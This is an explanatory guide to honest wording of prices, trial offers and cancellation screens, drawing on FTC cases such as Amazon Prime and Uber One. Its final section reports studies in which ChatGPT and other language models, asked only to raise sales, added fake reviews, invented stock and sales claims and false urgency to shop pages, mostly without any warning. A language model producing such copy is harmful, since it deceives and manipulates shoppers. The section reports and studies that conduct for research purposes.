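The neutral versions describe what the button does and avoid negatives where possible. Some people do want a reminder later, so "Not now" is honest if the shop also offers a permanent "No thanks".

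A single negative, such as "Tick here if you don't want our emails", is usually clear enough. But that wording signs up everyone who overlooks the box, so an empty box labelled "Email me offers" is better.

A shop can check for confusion more easily than for shame. It can show the label to ten people who haven't seen it before and ask each what will happen if they press the button or leave the box alone. If two or three get it wrong, the label needs rewriting, even if its grammar is correct.

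The shop should run this test on the finished page as well as the words. Mathur and colleagues found that greenfingers.com had greyed out the option to decline marketing messages, so it looked disabled even though people could still click it.

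## Drip pricing and the wording of trial offers

A price can mislead readers even when every figure is accurate. A hotel that advertises a room at $100 and adds a compulsory $35 fee on the payment page does charge $100 for the room. A website that says "Total due today: $1.99" may take exactly $1.99 today. These prices mislead because readers assume the first figure they see covers everything they will have to pay.

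### Dripped, itemised and optional charges

Drip pricing holds back a compulsory charge until late in the purchase, whereas itemised pricing, which economists call partitioned pricing, shows all the parts together, as in "$135 a night (room $100, resort fee $35)". Someone who reads that line knows the total before choosing. "$100 a night plus a 35% resort fee" contains the same information but leaves the reader to calculate the total, so the total should appear too, in the largest type.

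Optional extras differ from mandatory fees because the buyer can decline them and pay the advertised price. A hotel, for example, may reasonably mention breakfast after it gives the room rate. Some researchers define "drip pricing" more broadly. *Consumer Reactions to Drip Pricing*, which reports six studies, includes both optional and mandatory surcharges if the seller reveals them during the purchase.

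Sellers sometimes call a charge optional when it isn't. The FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees*, a staff guide to the American rule on hotel and ticket fees, counts a charge for towels as mandatory if guests have to pay it, since people expect towels with a room. The guide also counts a resort fee as mandatory if the hotel waives it only for guests who notice and complain, and a 3% card surcharge if the website offers no other workable way to pay.

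### A $100 room that costs $135

Suppose two hotels offer rooms that a buyer likes equally. One advertises $100 and adds a compulsory $35 resort fee at payment. The other advertises $120 and adds no fees. The first hotel looks $20 cheaper on the search page, so the buyer selects it and types in her name and dates. The payment page then shows $135, which is $15 more than the other hotel charges.

She would switch if going back took no effort, but she has to find the other hotel again, check that its room is still free and retype her details. If she would pay more than $15 to avoid that trouble, staying with the first hotel is sensible at this point, even though she would have chosen the other one had she seen both totals at the start. In general, the first hotel keeps her as long as its hidden fee is smaller than the saving it seemed to offer plus the amount she would pay to avoid searching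 again. If she would pay $20 to avoid it, the hotel could charge a fee of almost $40.

She also has no way of knowing that $120 is the rival's full price. Having just met one hidden fee, she may expect another.

Anchoring, the tendency to judge later figures against the first one, makes the fee easier to accept. The buyer has been thinking of the room as costing $100, so she may see $135 as $100 plus an annoying extra and never compare it with $120. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it, may also make her reluctant to give up the room, because she already half regards it as hers.

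A hotel that includes all fees in its advertised price looks more expensive on search pages than competitors that hide theirs. It loses customers as a result, which gives it a reason to start hiding fees too.

### The StubHub experiment

In August 2015, the ticket resale site StubHub tested the effect of showing fees late on several million American users. Since January 2014, the site had shown full prices from the start. It randomly assigned half its users to see prices without the buyer fee, about 15%, until checkout, while the other half still saw the full price from the start. Blake, Moshary and colleagues analysed the results in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2020).

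Users who saw the fee late brought in almost 21% more revenue per person. They were 14.1% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent 5.4% more. At least 28% of the extra revenue came from people choosing more expensive tickets. These buyers tended to get better seats for the extra money, often in the front rows, but they chose them from a list of prices that left out the fee.

Click records fit the hotel example well. Of the users who saw prices without fees, 28.0% selected a ticket, compared with 23.6% of those who saw full prices. At the final page, however, 18.5% of the users first shown prices without fees completed the purchase, compared with 33.4% of those shown full prices. Many people evidently objected to the fee when they saw it, but too few to offset the larger number who had reached that page. Fewer than a quarter went back to look for a cheaper ticket.

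Users who went back to the listings still couldn't see the fee, so they had to work it out for each ticket or go through to checkout again. Users in the late-fee group were twice as likely as the others to view three or more listings.

Experience with the site weakened the effect only a little. Among people who had visited at least ten times, showing fees only at checkout still raised revenue by 15%. After the experiment, StubHub moved everyone to checkout fees, and over the next three months buyers who had already encountered them spent about as much as buyers who hadn't. Blake and colleagues treat the comparison by experience as suggestive, since frequent visitors may differ from new ones in other ways, such as income. Still, it counts against the defence that customers soon learn to expect a fee.

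In the 2015 experiment, StubHub assigned browsers, not people, to the two groups, so someone who switched from a phone to a laptop could see both versions. An earlier experiment, in 2012, avoided this problem by assigning whole events. StubHub showed full prices for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches, and people were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches. That estimate (p = 0.076) is much less certain than the 2015 one, but it is in the same direction.

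Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Sutter (2019) got a different result, as Blake and colleagues report, when they studied more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people began a purchase, but more also gave up at the end, so the hidden surcharge had no net effect on demand. The researchers argued that leaving a web page is so easy that drip pricing can't have much effect online. StubHub's users could leave just as easily, so that explanation is incomplete. The number of options may matter more. A cinema customer usually has one film in mind, whereas StubHub's users were comparing many tickets at different prices, as people do when they shop for hotels or shoes.

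A business that looks only at revenue will see a strong case for hiding its fees. The experiment can't show how buyers felt afterwards. Buyers who were shown the fees late were slightly more likely to return to StubHub, but the difference was close to zero among people who had logged in before the experiment.

### "Total due today: $1.99"

The missing charge in a trial offer comes days or weeks after the purchase. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed on 2 June, accuses Genesis Tech, a group of online subscription businesses, of drawing people into subscriptions with copy that seemed to describe a single small payment. The table gives three of the alleged examples.

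| Product | Prominent wording | Later charge, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| PDF Guru, a document editor | "Total due today: $1.99" | $49.99 a month after seven days |
| Nebula, a horoscope service | "You will be charged only $5" | $45 every 30 days after a seven-day trial |
| Wisey, a self-help course (e-book add-on) | "$9.99 only!" | $45 a month after the first month |

PDF Guru's line is literally true, but the context suggests a one-time payment, even if a careful reader might take "today" as a hint that more is due later. According to the complaint, advertisements described the service as free, and visitors uploaded and edited a document before they saw any price, then had to pay to download it. Someone who wants one file back has little reason to expect a subscription, let alone one that costs 25 times as much each month as the payment on the screen.

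"You will be charged only $5" is worse because it is true only if the reader adds "today". Under the terms the FTC describes, a customer who did nothing would pay $50 by the end of the first week. An analysis on Mondaq (2026) nevertheless lists the phrase among those that can cause trouble even if technically true.

The small print on PDF Guru's pages gave the monthly price, the length of the trial and the need to cancel a day before it ended, all in one plain sentence that the FTC quotes. The wording is hard to improve, but the FTC objects that it appeared in small grey text on a grey background, and on some screens only after scrolling. An AI assistant could write the same sentence in good faith for a client who then hides it.

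Genesis Tech's defenders could fairly say that customers need a "total due today" line to know what they will pay now. The line should stay, with the next payment beside it in the same size: "Due today: $1.99. Due 14 June: $49.99, then monthly until you cancel."

Because American law looks at the net impression of an offer, the Mondaq analysis warns that even clear terms at checkout may not cure earlier messages about a free or one-off service. Disclosure just before payment may also come too late because, the FTC argues, people who have uploaded a file or answered a quiz have a reason to continue so that they don't lose their effort. The hotel buyer is in the same position when she reaches the payment page with her details already filled in.

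Units of time can also hide part of a price. Wisey allegedly showed its one-month plan as $0.66 a day, which matches the introductory price of $19.99. After the first month, the price was $59.99, or about $2 a day. Lumi, a fashion service in the same group, offered "the first 28 days" for $19.99 and then charged $39.99 every four weeks. The FTC says the 28 days was misleading because customers had to cancel 24 hours before the end and so had only 27. Charging every four weeks also means thirteen payments a year, when many readers would expect twelve.

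These are still allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) granted a temporary restraining order on 4 June. Five American companies in the group, and five people the FTC names as their owners or officers, at first opposed a preliminary injunction but later agreed to one. Ten Cypriot companies did not respond in writing to the restraining order, according to a separate injunction from the court. The court has not yet decided the case, according to the FTC's announcement.

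### The American fee rule

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025), which took effect on 12 May 2025, bans drip pricing for live-event tickets and short-term lodging in the United States. Under it, the hotel in the example must advertise $135, and a ticket resale site can't do what StubHub did and hold back a compulsory buyer fee until checkout.

Sellers may itemise the total, but the total must be more prominent than the other prices. They can leave taxes, shipping and optional extras out of it at first, as long as they disclose these charges before asking for payment. Any final amount they then show must be at least as prominent as the earlier total.

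The rule also affects what sellers call their fees. The FTC guide tells them to avoid vague names such as "convenience fee", "service fee" and "processing fee", and to say what the money is for. A hotel that charges an "environmental fee" has to spend it on the environment. The guide gives the views of FTC staff and doesn't bind the Commission. Breaking the rule itself can cost more than $53,000 per violation, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Today's the Day the FTC's Junk Fees Rule Goes Into Effect* (2025).

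The FTC first proposed a fees rule for every industry and then narrowed it, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Issues FAQs on Fees Rule* (2025). The narrower rule doesn't cover a shoe shop that sells to Americans, but Section 5's general ban on deception still applies to the shop.

### Doxo and the autumn cases

The FTC has used Section 5 against hidden fees in several other industries. Doxo, a website for paying household bills, agreed to pay $2.1 million in a settlement announced on 17 August 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), the FTC alleged that Doxo added a "delivery fee" and disclosed it only at the last payment step, in small, greyed-out print. Doxo also allegedly didn't make clear that it waived the fee only for some payment methods. The proposed order would bar Doxo and two of its founders from misrepresenting the total cost or the purpose of any fee.

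Four more cases followed between 26 October and 6 November. The table summarises their price claims from Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026).

| Company | Allegation about prices | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar General, a retailer | Charged more at the till than the prices on its shelves and labels | Lawsuit by the FTC and 20 states |
| Toast, a supplier of restaurant payment systems | Advertised a $0 plan without adequately disclosing its charges; added $0.99 to some diners' online orders | Lawsuit by the FTC with state and local authorities |
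| Riverside Payments, a payment processor | Promised savings and "risk-free" cancellation while obscuring fees, including $695 for leaving early | Proposed settlement: $32 million judgment, suspended on payment of $600,000 |
| Progress Residential, a landlord | Advertised rents that left out mandatory fees | Proposed settlement of $49.75 million, subject to court approval |

Progress Residential is the closest to the hotel example, and the remedy is the same. The company would have to advertise the total monthly rent, including compulsory recurring fees. Dollar General's alleged conduct isn't drip pricing, because a shelf label with the wrong price is simply false.

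These cases show what the FTC is willing to challenge, but they are weak evidence of how courts would rule, because two are unproven complaints and the companies settled the others.

### The proposed EU ban

The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law, would ban drip pricing in every industry. According to Kennedy van der Laan, the price shown at the start would have to include taxes as well as fees. The American rule, by contrast, lets sellers add tax later. Businesses would also have to give clearer information before a free trial ends.

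### Taxes, delivery and "from $49"

American sales tax depends on where the buyer lives, so a shop can't print one tax-inclusive price for the whole country. "$49 plus sales tax" is honest, and Americans are used to it, but they still spend more when the tax is left off. In a grocery-store study that Blake and colleagues discuss, leaving a 7.35% tax off the displayed price raised revenue by about 8%, even though the correct rate was the most common answer when shoppers were asked about the tax. Once a shopper has entered an address, the shop can calculate the tax and should show it. Hotels have less excuse for leaving tax out, since their taxes usually depend on where the hotel is.

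Delivery costs vary with the address too, and the American rule treats them like taxes. Delivery charges must reasonably reflect what the seller pays for shipping, or a seller could advertise $9 shoes and charge $30 for postage. Handling charges count as part of the price. The shoe shop's compulsory €6 handling charge is the same for everyone and belongs in the price of the trainers. If delivery is also a flat €5, the shop only needs to add a short phrase, as in "€45 plus €5 delivery".

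"From $49" is acceptable under the FTC's guidance if people can book at that price and the advertisement isn't otherwise misleading. The $49 has to include every compulsory fee. It is harder to say how many rooms must be available at that price. If a hotel charges $49 on four nights in November and at least $110 on every other night, an advertisement for summer holidays that says "from $49" would attract people who could not get that price. The hotel could fairly advertise "from $49 on selected nights in November".

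The guidance is stricter when the price depends on location. A business that advertises across a region with different local prices should state the highest total that applies there. The two rules are consistent if the test is whether readers can avoid the higher price. They can choose a cheaper seat or a quieter night, but they can't easily move to a town with lower prices.

Member discounts raise a similar problem. If the shoe shop sells trainers for €45, or €40 to club members, the banner can show both prices, but €45 should be more prominent. Otherwise, most readers will expect to pay €40 and later discover that they can't.

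### Rewriting a price line and a trial offer

The hotel's advertisement needs only one more piece of information from the client, the amount of any compulsory charge:

> "Rooms just $100 a night!"
>
> "$135 a night plus tax, including the $35 resort fee."

More simply, the hotel could also drop the fee and charge $135 for the room. If it worries about looking expensive beside rivals that hide their fees, it can add "No other fees at checkout", provided that is true. That line would also have helped the $120 hotel, because the buyer had no reason to trust its price.

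For the trial offer, suppose the shoe shop wants to let people try its free-delivery club for €1:

> "Try free delivery for just €1! Total due today: €1."
>
> "€1 for the first 30 days, then €4.99 a month until you cancel. Cancel by [date] to pay only €1."

The button can say "Start for €1, then €4.99 a month". With both prices in one sentence, the shop would have to rewrite the offer to hide the later one, whereas it could easily shrink a separate line of terms. The website should fill in the last day the customer can cancel without paying more. If the shop requires a day's notice, that is day 29, and the offer should either say so or give customers the full 30 days.

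## Obstructive cancellation wording

Under the shoe shop's trial offer, members pay only €1 if they cancel by a certain date, which is fair only if they can work out how to cancel in time. Some businesses make cancelling hard by adding screens, and some use wording that makes it unclear which button ends the subscription. A copywriter may have no say over the number of screens but usually writes the button labels.

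### How words and steps combine

The length of a cancellation process is separate from its clarity. If each of four screens has a large button marked "Cancel membership", a member has to press it four times, which is annoying but not confusing. A single screen can still confuse members if its only buttons are "Keep my benefits" and "Not now", because neither plainly ends the membership.

Vague wording does more damage when there are more screens. Suppose 10% of the people trying to cancel press the wrong button or give up at each screen. About 66% will get through four screens (0.9⁴) and 81% through two. If clearer labels cut the loss at each screen to 2%, about 92% will get through four screens and 96% through two. These rates are invented, but they show that removing screens can leave much of the problem in place if the remaining labels are vague.

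The table lists common wording on cancellation screens and when a shop could fairly use it.

| Wording | Effect on someone who wants to leave | When it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue" or "Manage benefits" as the way out | Hides which button leads to cancellation | Rarely, since "Cancel membership" is just as easy to write |
| "You'll lose free delivery" | Draws attention to the loss | If it is true and appears once, beside a cancel button |
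| "Are you sure?" | Asks for the same decision again | Once, if pressing the wrong button would be hard to undo |
| "Pause instead" | Offers a substitute that people can mistake for cancelling | If the restart date and price are beside it |
| "Keep my plan" as the largest button | Draws hurried readers towards staying | If the cancel button is as easy to see |

Loss warnings are the hardest of these to judge, because some are essential. If a photo storage service deletes its customers' pictures when they cancel, it should say so, give the date, and let people download the pictures first. A separate confirmation screen is reasonable in this case because an accidental cancellation would cause a permanent loss. A member who leaves a free-delivery club by accident can rejoin, so one sentence about when free delivery ends is enough.

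A warning that puts a value on the loss needs evidence. "You'll lose €20 of savings a month" would be false for a member who orders one pair of shoes a year. Even for a member who does save €20 on delivery, the line leaves out the €4.99 fee, so the real loss is about €15.

### Amazon Prime

The largest case about cancellation concerns Prime, Amazon's subscription for free delivery and other benefits. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people without their consent and knowingly made it difficult to cancel. According to the complaint, joining took one or two clicks, while the cancellation process, which Amazon's staff called "Iliad", involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. With nearly four options per page on average, members depended heavily on the labels to find the one that led to cancellation.

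The Federal Trade Commission presented internal comments as proof that the company's executives and employees knew about the problems. They included a remark that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and a description of leading people into unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". The comments are damaging, but neither mentions the cancellation screens, and the second is about how people joined.

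Before the trial, the court rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). That ruling weakens the position of other sellers who might argue that the meaning of a "simple" way to cancel is unclear. A jury trial began in Seattle on 22 September 2025, but the parties settled that week, so the jury never decided whether Prime's cancellation process was unlawful.

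Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Willkie, 2025). In a statement, the company said it works "incredibly hard" to make joining and cancelling clear and simple (Fortune, 2025). The FTC had also sued two executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, who paid nothing but must comply with the settlement order for three years.

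The refunds were for an estimated 35 million people, at up to $51 each, or a little over three months of Prime at $14.99 a month. They covered both unwanted enrolments and delayed cancellations, so the total doesn't measure what the cancellation process alone cost customers.

The settlement also requires Amazon to let customers cancel Prime by the same method they used to join, and cancelling must not be difficult, costly or time-consuming. The sign-up pages must explain how to cancel and include a clear button for declining Prime. Amazon can no longer label that button "No, I don't want Free Shipping", wording similar to the shaming refusals on newsletter pop-ups.

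### Uber One

The case against Uber has much more detail about cancellation wording, although the court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. Uber One costs $9.99 a month or $96 a year and offers savings on rides and food deliveries. Uber advertised that members could "cancel anytime". The FTC's *First Amended Complaint*, which 21 states and the District of Columbia joined, alleges that cancelling took at least 12 actions over seven screens, even for someone who made no mistakes.

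On the first three screens, members had to find the account page, then the Uber One page, then a button marked "Manage membership". The table describes the other four screens.

| Screen | Buttons | What the FTC objects to |
|---|---|---|
| Membership details | "End membership", in smaller text at the bottom | This is the first mention of leaving |
| Survey about reasons for leaving | "Keep Uber One" (prominent) and "Continue" (faded) | Members can't go on without choosing an answer |
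| Offer to pause for one month | "Pause Uber One" (prominent) and "No thanks" (subdued) | Neither button mentions cancelling, and the way out has changed position |
| Offer of a lower price | "Claim Offer" (prominent) and "End Uber One" | Only here can a member finally cancel |

"No thanks" is a poor label on the pause screen, though it works for declining a newsletter. Members can't tell from it whether they are about to cancel or go back to their account. "Cancel without pausing" would be clear. That change wouldn't remove any of the seven screens, but fewer people would pause by accident and start paying again a month later.

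The complaint describes a worse process for people who tried to cancel within 48 hours of their billing date. For much of the period it covers, these members couldn't see the "End membership" button. Others went through the survey and both offers, then reached a screen claiming they could save $25 each month if they stayed. Its "Close" button often sent them back to the survey. Small print told them to contact support, usually without explaining how.

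A member who went round this loop once and then found the right help page could need up to 32 actions on 23 screens, and then have to wait for a customer service agent. The complaint also describes a shorter route of 14 actions on 10 screens for people who opened the help menu first. It calls that route less likely because Uber's instructions sent people to the account page.

Two alleged practices made the 48-hour limit more harmful. Uber billed people before the date it had given them, and from 2022 it ended a free trial as soon as someone cancelled. Members therefore had a reason to wait until the last day, when it was already too late to cancel in the app. According to the FTC, Uber wrote in an internal document that the 2022 policy was meant to "minimize the number of early quitters", and acknowledged in another, from November 2023, that the 48-hour limit caused "customer frustration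 due to lack of transparency".

Uber denies breaking the law. Its spokesperson told the ABA Journal that members can now cancel in the app at any time and that most people need 20 seconds or less. If that is accurate, Uber has fixed the worst part of the process. But the figure doesn't show whether the labels were clear, since most members could cancel quickly while a minority gave up or paused their membership by mistake. Jacobs reports in *Uber sued by FTC and states over deceptive billing and cancellation practices* that Uber has also argued that the lawsuit, if successful, could disrupt most subscription services. Many services do use surveys and offers like these, but that doesn't make them legal.

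In spring 2026, a federal judge in California allowed most of the FTC's case against Uber to continue. Berge (2026) explains in *FTC v. Uber* that the judge had to accept the FTC's factual allegations as true at that stage, and therefore declined to rule that the cancellation process was "simple". The judge also questioned whether telling people to cancel "in the app" was adequate if the button was hard to find, or if people near their billing date had to contact support instead.

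The judge dismissed the FTC's objection to Uber's "$0 delivery fee" claim because Uber had limited the offer to "eligible" orders, so a reasonable customer wouldn't expect free delivery on every order. Uber had put no such limit beside "Cancel anytime".

In the latest reported dispute over evidence, on 9 June 2026, a magistrate judge refused to give Uber more time to hand over data and said it had been in "nonstop violation" of an April deadline (Atkins, 2026, *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*). That criticism was about Uber's conduct in the lawsuit and doesn't help show whether its cancellation process was lawful.

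### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC brought both cases under ROSCA, which requires "simple" cancellation but doesn't define it. The agency also tried to write a more exact standard. Its existing Negative Option Rule dates from 1973 and covers only plans in which a seller announces a shipment and sends it unless the customer declines, as book clubs used to do. It doesn't cover automatic renewals or free trials.

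*Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) traces the FTC's attempt to replace the earlier rule. The FTC began in October 2019, published a proposal in 2023, and announced the final "click-to-cancel" rule on 16 October 2024, after a 3–2 vote and more than 16,000 public comments. The new rule would have covered negative options in every medium. Sellers would have had to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up and let customers cancel through the medium they had used to join, so a shop that sold memberships online could not have required customers to phone to cancel.

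Industry groups challenged the rule within days. On 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply, the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit struck it down. The court held that the FTC had skipped a preliminary cost-benefit analysis, which the law requires for rules with an economic impact above $100 million. The court did not decide whether cancelling should be as easy as joining.

The FTC started again on 11 March 2026 with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early request for comments without a draft rule. The FTC asked whether to keep the 1973 rule, revive parts of the 2024 one or try something else, such as educating consumers. Comments were due by 13 April. Mondaq's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) called the restart surprising, because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had told Congress in May 2025 that winning court cases protects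 consumers better than spending years on a rule.

Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026) reports that complaints about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. The rise could reflect more subscriptions or more publicity about them, as well as worse behaviour by sellers. The FTC has also asked businesses how long cancellation takes by each method and how much that varies among customers. Those figures would be better evidence than complaints, particularly if they included people who started to cancel and didn't finish.

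As of September 2026, the FTC had not announced a new rule or a timetable, according to Mondaq's *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). About 30 states have their own laws on renewals or cancellation. New York City's rule, in effect since 1 October 2026, requires businesses to make cancelling as simple as enrolling and bars them from obscuring the instructions. The FTC still sues individual companies. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026) describes a 2 October lawsuit against a contact lens retailer, partly for allegedly failing to adequately disclose how customers could cancel automatic refills.

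Cancelling a membership should usually be easier than joining, because the business already has the address and card details the member may have had to enter when signing up. "As easy as joining" is a useful standard, but a business that applies it mechanically could use a long sign-up form to justify an equally long cancellation process.

### The termination button in the EU proposal

According to Legal 500, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require the online termination function to be easy to find, clearly visible and continuously available. The FTC alleges that Uber's cancellation button was at the bottom of a fourth screen and disappeared two days before each payment. Such a button would not meet those requirements.

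The button's reported label, "terminate the contract here", sounds formal for a shoe shop's website, but customers are unlikely to mistake it for a way to pause the contract or close a window. If the proposal passes in its present form, a shop could presumably still show one offer beside the button. But the proposal would require leaving to be no more burdensome than joining, so a shop that let customers join with two clicks would have trouble defending three screens of offers.

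### When a retention offer becomes obstruction

A retention offer is a discount, pause or cheaper plan that a business proposes to someone who is leaving. Some customers welcome one. A member going abroad for the summer may prefer a pause to cancelling and signing up again in September, and someone who can't justify €4.99 a month might happily pay €2.99. These people may not know such options exist, so a business that never mentions them can lose customers who would rather have stayed.

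However, most people who want to cancel may not want any offer. The FTC's complaint cites an internal Uber test in which 85% of paying members who wanted to cancel would not have kept the subscription even for $1. This is the FTC's account of one company's test, but $1 is a very generous offer for a service that costs $9.99 a month. If the figure is right, the survey, the pause and the discount could have persuaded at most 15 of every 100 members who wanted to cancel, and only delayed the rest.

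It can still be acceptable to make an offer to customers who are cancelling, because the offer need not delay them. A shop can show it on the same screen as the cancel button. To check that the offer adds no steps, the shop can count the clicks needed to cancel while ignoring it, then cross the offer out on a plan of its screens and see whether the count stays the same.

One offer is normally enough when a member tries to cancel. A shop that wants to offer a pause to students going away and a discount to people short of money can put both on one screen, in two short lines. Cancellation becomes obstructive when refusing the pause brings up the discount, and refusing the discount brings up a longer pause, because members have to repeat a decision they have already made.

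Shops sometimes survey customers who are cancelling before showing them an offer, so they can choose the most suitable one. A person who ticks "too expensive" sees a discount, and a person who ticks "not using it" sees a pause. That helps people who want an offer, but everyone else has to explain themselves before they can leave. A shop that wants to know why people leave can ask them after cancelling the membership and make the question optional. It will get fewer answers, but they will probably be more honest, because nobody has to click an answer just to reach the next screen.

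An offer can also come after the cancellation, as in "Your membership has ended. Rejoin by 31 July for €2.99 a month." By then it can't keep anyone from leaving. This timing works less well for an offer to pause, because a member who wanted a pause has already lost the membership. The pause option therefore belongs beside the cancel button.

The way to cancel must stay clear even when the shop makes an offer to keep the member. A "No thanks" button beside a discount leaves people unsure whether they have cancelled, and "Close" is even less clear. The button should say "Cancel membership" on every screen where the member can cancel. "Take a break" sounds like an end to payments, so the offer needs to give the date when payments resume. "50% off!" needs to be accompanied by how long the discount lasts and the price afterwards.

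When a shop gives discounts only to customers who threaten to leave, loyal members pay more. Some people reasonably object that this is unfair, but their objection is to the shop's pricing and doesn't show that the offer obstructs anyone.

### Rewriting four screens as two

Suppose the shoe shop has replaced its phone line with an online process, and an assistant has drafted these four screens for members who want to leave the free-delivery club:

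| Screen | Message | Buttons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Wait! You're about to lose all your member benefits." | "Keep my benefits" and "Continue" |
| 2 | "Tell us why you're thinking of leaving." | "Keep my plan" and "Continue" |
| 3 | "Need a break? Pause instead!" | "Pause" and "No thanks" |
| 4 | "Are you sure? Free delivery is hard to give up." | "Keep my plan" and "Finish" |

None of the four screens has a button that mentions cancelling, and three have a button for keeping the membership. The pause has no end date, and the member never learns whether free delivery stops today or at the end of the month they have paid for. The shop could replace all four screens with one for the decision and one to confirm it.

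> "Cancel your free-delivery membership?"
>
> "If you cancel, you won't pay again, and free delivery will continue until 30 June. If you pause for July instead, free delivery and the €4.99 monthly payment will both restart on 1 August."
>
> Buttons: "Cancel membership", "Pause for July" and "Keep membership"

After the member presses "Cancel membership", the next screen confirms it:

A cancellation screen without obstructive wording could read, "You've cancelled your membership. Free delivery continues until 30 June, and we've emailed you a confirmation." It could then ask, "Would you like to tell us why you left? (Optional)" and offer a button labelled "Back to the shop".

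The new version still offers the pause because some members will want it, but members can cancel without first declining it. It replaces the loss warning with a date the member can use. It also drops "Are you sure?" because the heading already includes a request for confirmation, and the survey can no longer delay cancellation.

The assistant can't write this copy from the original brief alone. The shop has to confirm that it offers a pause, that members who cancel keep the month they've paid for, and that it sends the email. Its website also has to fill in the dates for each member. If a payment takes two days to stop, the shop should fix the delay or give the real deadline on the sign-up page, since "you won't pay again" would be false for anyone who cancels on 29 June.

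The members' account page needs a visible "Cancel membership" link, because the two clear screens only help people who can find them. The shop should also make the three buttons the same size and equally easy to see.

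## What language models write when given a sales goal

Language models often add dark patterns to shop pages when asked only to increase sales. In the two main studies, researchers gave models ordinary business requests and counted the dark patterns in the results. One team found at least one on every finished page, and the other found them in more than half of the page components it collected. Both teams counted dark patterns in colours and layout as well as wording, and wording made up a small part of the total in the larger study.

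### Twenty pages for a shoe shop

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 people online to build web pages with ChatGPT for an imaginary shop that sold well-known sports brands and its own sneaker, "The Schu". Ten made a product page and ten made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked ChatGPT for two rounds of changes to get more customers to buy The Schu or join the newsletter.

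The researchers wanted ChatGPT to choose the methods, so they excluded anyone whose prompts named a design element such as a button, asked for a specific change such as enlarging something, or used words like "force". A prompt such as "We need to get more people to buy our product" was acceptable.

Fourteen of the 20 first versions had no dark patterns. After the two rounds of changes, every page had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The product pages averaged six and the sign-up pages three. Of the 101 instances on the final pages, 57 belonged to seven types that depend mainly on what the page tells the reader. None of these types had appeared on a first version.

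| Type | Instances on the 20 final pages |
|---|---|
| Discounts | 18 |
| Reviews and testimonials | 11 |
| Limited-time messages | 11 |
| Low-stock messages | 7 |
| High-demand messages | 6 |
| Countdown timers | 2 |
| Confirmshaming | 2 |

There were no real discounts, customers or stock, so ChatGPT made up the facts behind these messages. It also made up the ordinary prices, which do no harm in a draft if the shop replaces them. A shopkeeper will notice a wrong price, but can more easily overlook "Over 10,000 units sold!", which ChatGPT suggested to one participant, or a warm review from a customer who doesn't exist, because both look like finished copy.

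ChatGPT often explained what the additions were for. In one reply, it suggested messages such as "Only a few left!" to "create a fear of missing out (FOMO)". The replies that produced the final pages combined six persuasive strategies on average. Some were legitimate, such as a money-back guarantee, provided the shop would honour it.

Sixteen of the 20 conversations contained no caution, and the other four contained only hints of it. ChatGPT told one participant that a pre-ticked newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions", which is a warning about the shop's reputation. It advised another to replace an invented review with real feedback "if available". It suggested that a third offer loyalty points, "even if imaginary for now".

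Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages. When the researchers asked about the design's morality, four raised concerns, including fake reviews, needless urgency and offers that made the newsletter hard to decline. One participant called the page legitimate while mentioning that its reviews were invented. People might be more careful with a real shop, but these participants had some web experience and were answering a direct question about morality. Seventeen also thought that whoever wrote the prompts should be responsible for the page's effects.

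Krauß and colleagues then tried the prompts from five of the conversations on two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pages had two to six dark patterns, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's had zero to two, though Gemini sometimes described changes without making them. ChatGPT's original pages had one to nine, but the comparison is biased against ChatGPT because the researchers picked three of the five conversations for the many dark patterns it had produced in them. Claude gave the only explicit warning, asking the user to consider legal compliance and ethics after adding what it called "several aggressive tactics" to the page.

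### A larger test and its scoring

Chen and colleagues tested four models from early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3. They asked each model for 15 components of an online shop, such as a deal banner, a shopping cart and a screen for cancelling a membership. Each request used a system prompt with business goals, one with usability rules, or one with neither. They ran every combination six times, which produced 1,080 components.

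Of these, 603 (55.8%) had at least one dark pattern and 330 had two or more. The rate was 100% for deal banners and 81.9% for cancellation screens, but only 5.6% for search panels. Across the four models, it ranged from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini.

Four people with a background in interaction design judged the components using the classification by Gray and colleagues. They disagreed a lot at first, so they wrote more detailed criteria. Their agreement then averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. A dark pattern counted only if at least two of the four marked it in the same component.

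The annotators also relied on the models' explanations. Chen and colleagues had asked each model why the component looked as it did, what would make it appear and what users could do with it. The answers sometimes exposed a problem that the picture didn't show, such as a sign-up window that could not be closed and would open when a shopper added something to the cart.

But this method makes some verdicts depend on text that no shopper would see. For example, a model might write that it chose red to "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales". The annotators counted this use of colour as a dark pattern, but they might not have counted the same button if the model had given a blander explanation. Colour accounts for 226 of the 1,061 instances they recorded, or about a fifth. If a dark pattern is defined by its effect on readers, a red "Buy now" button is a weak example.

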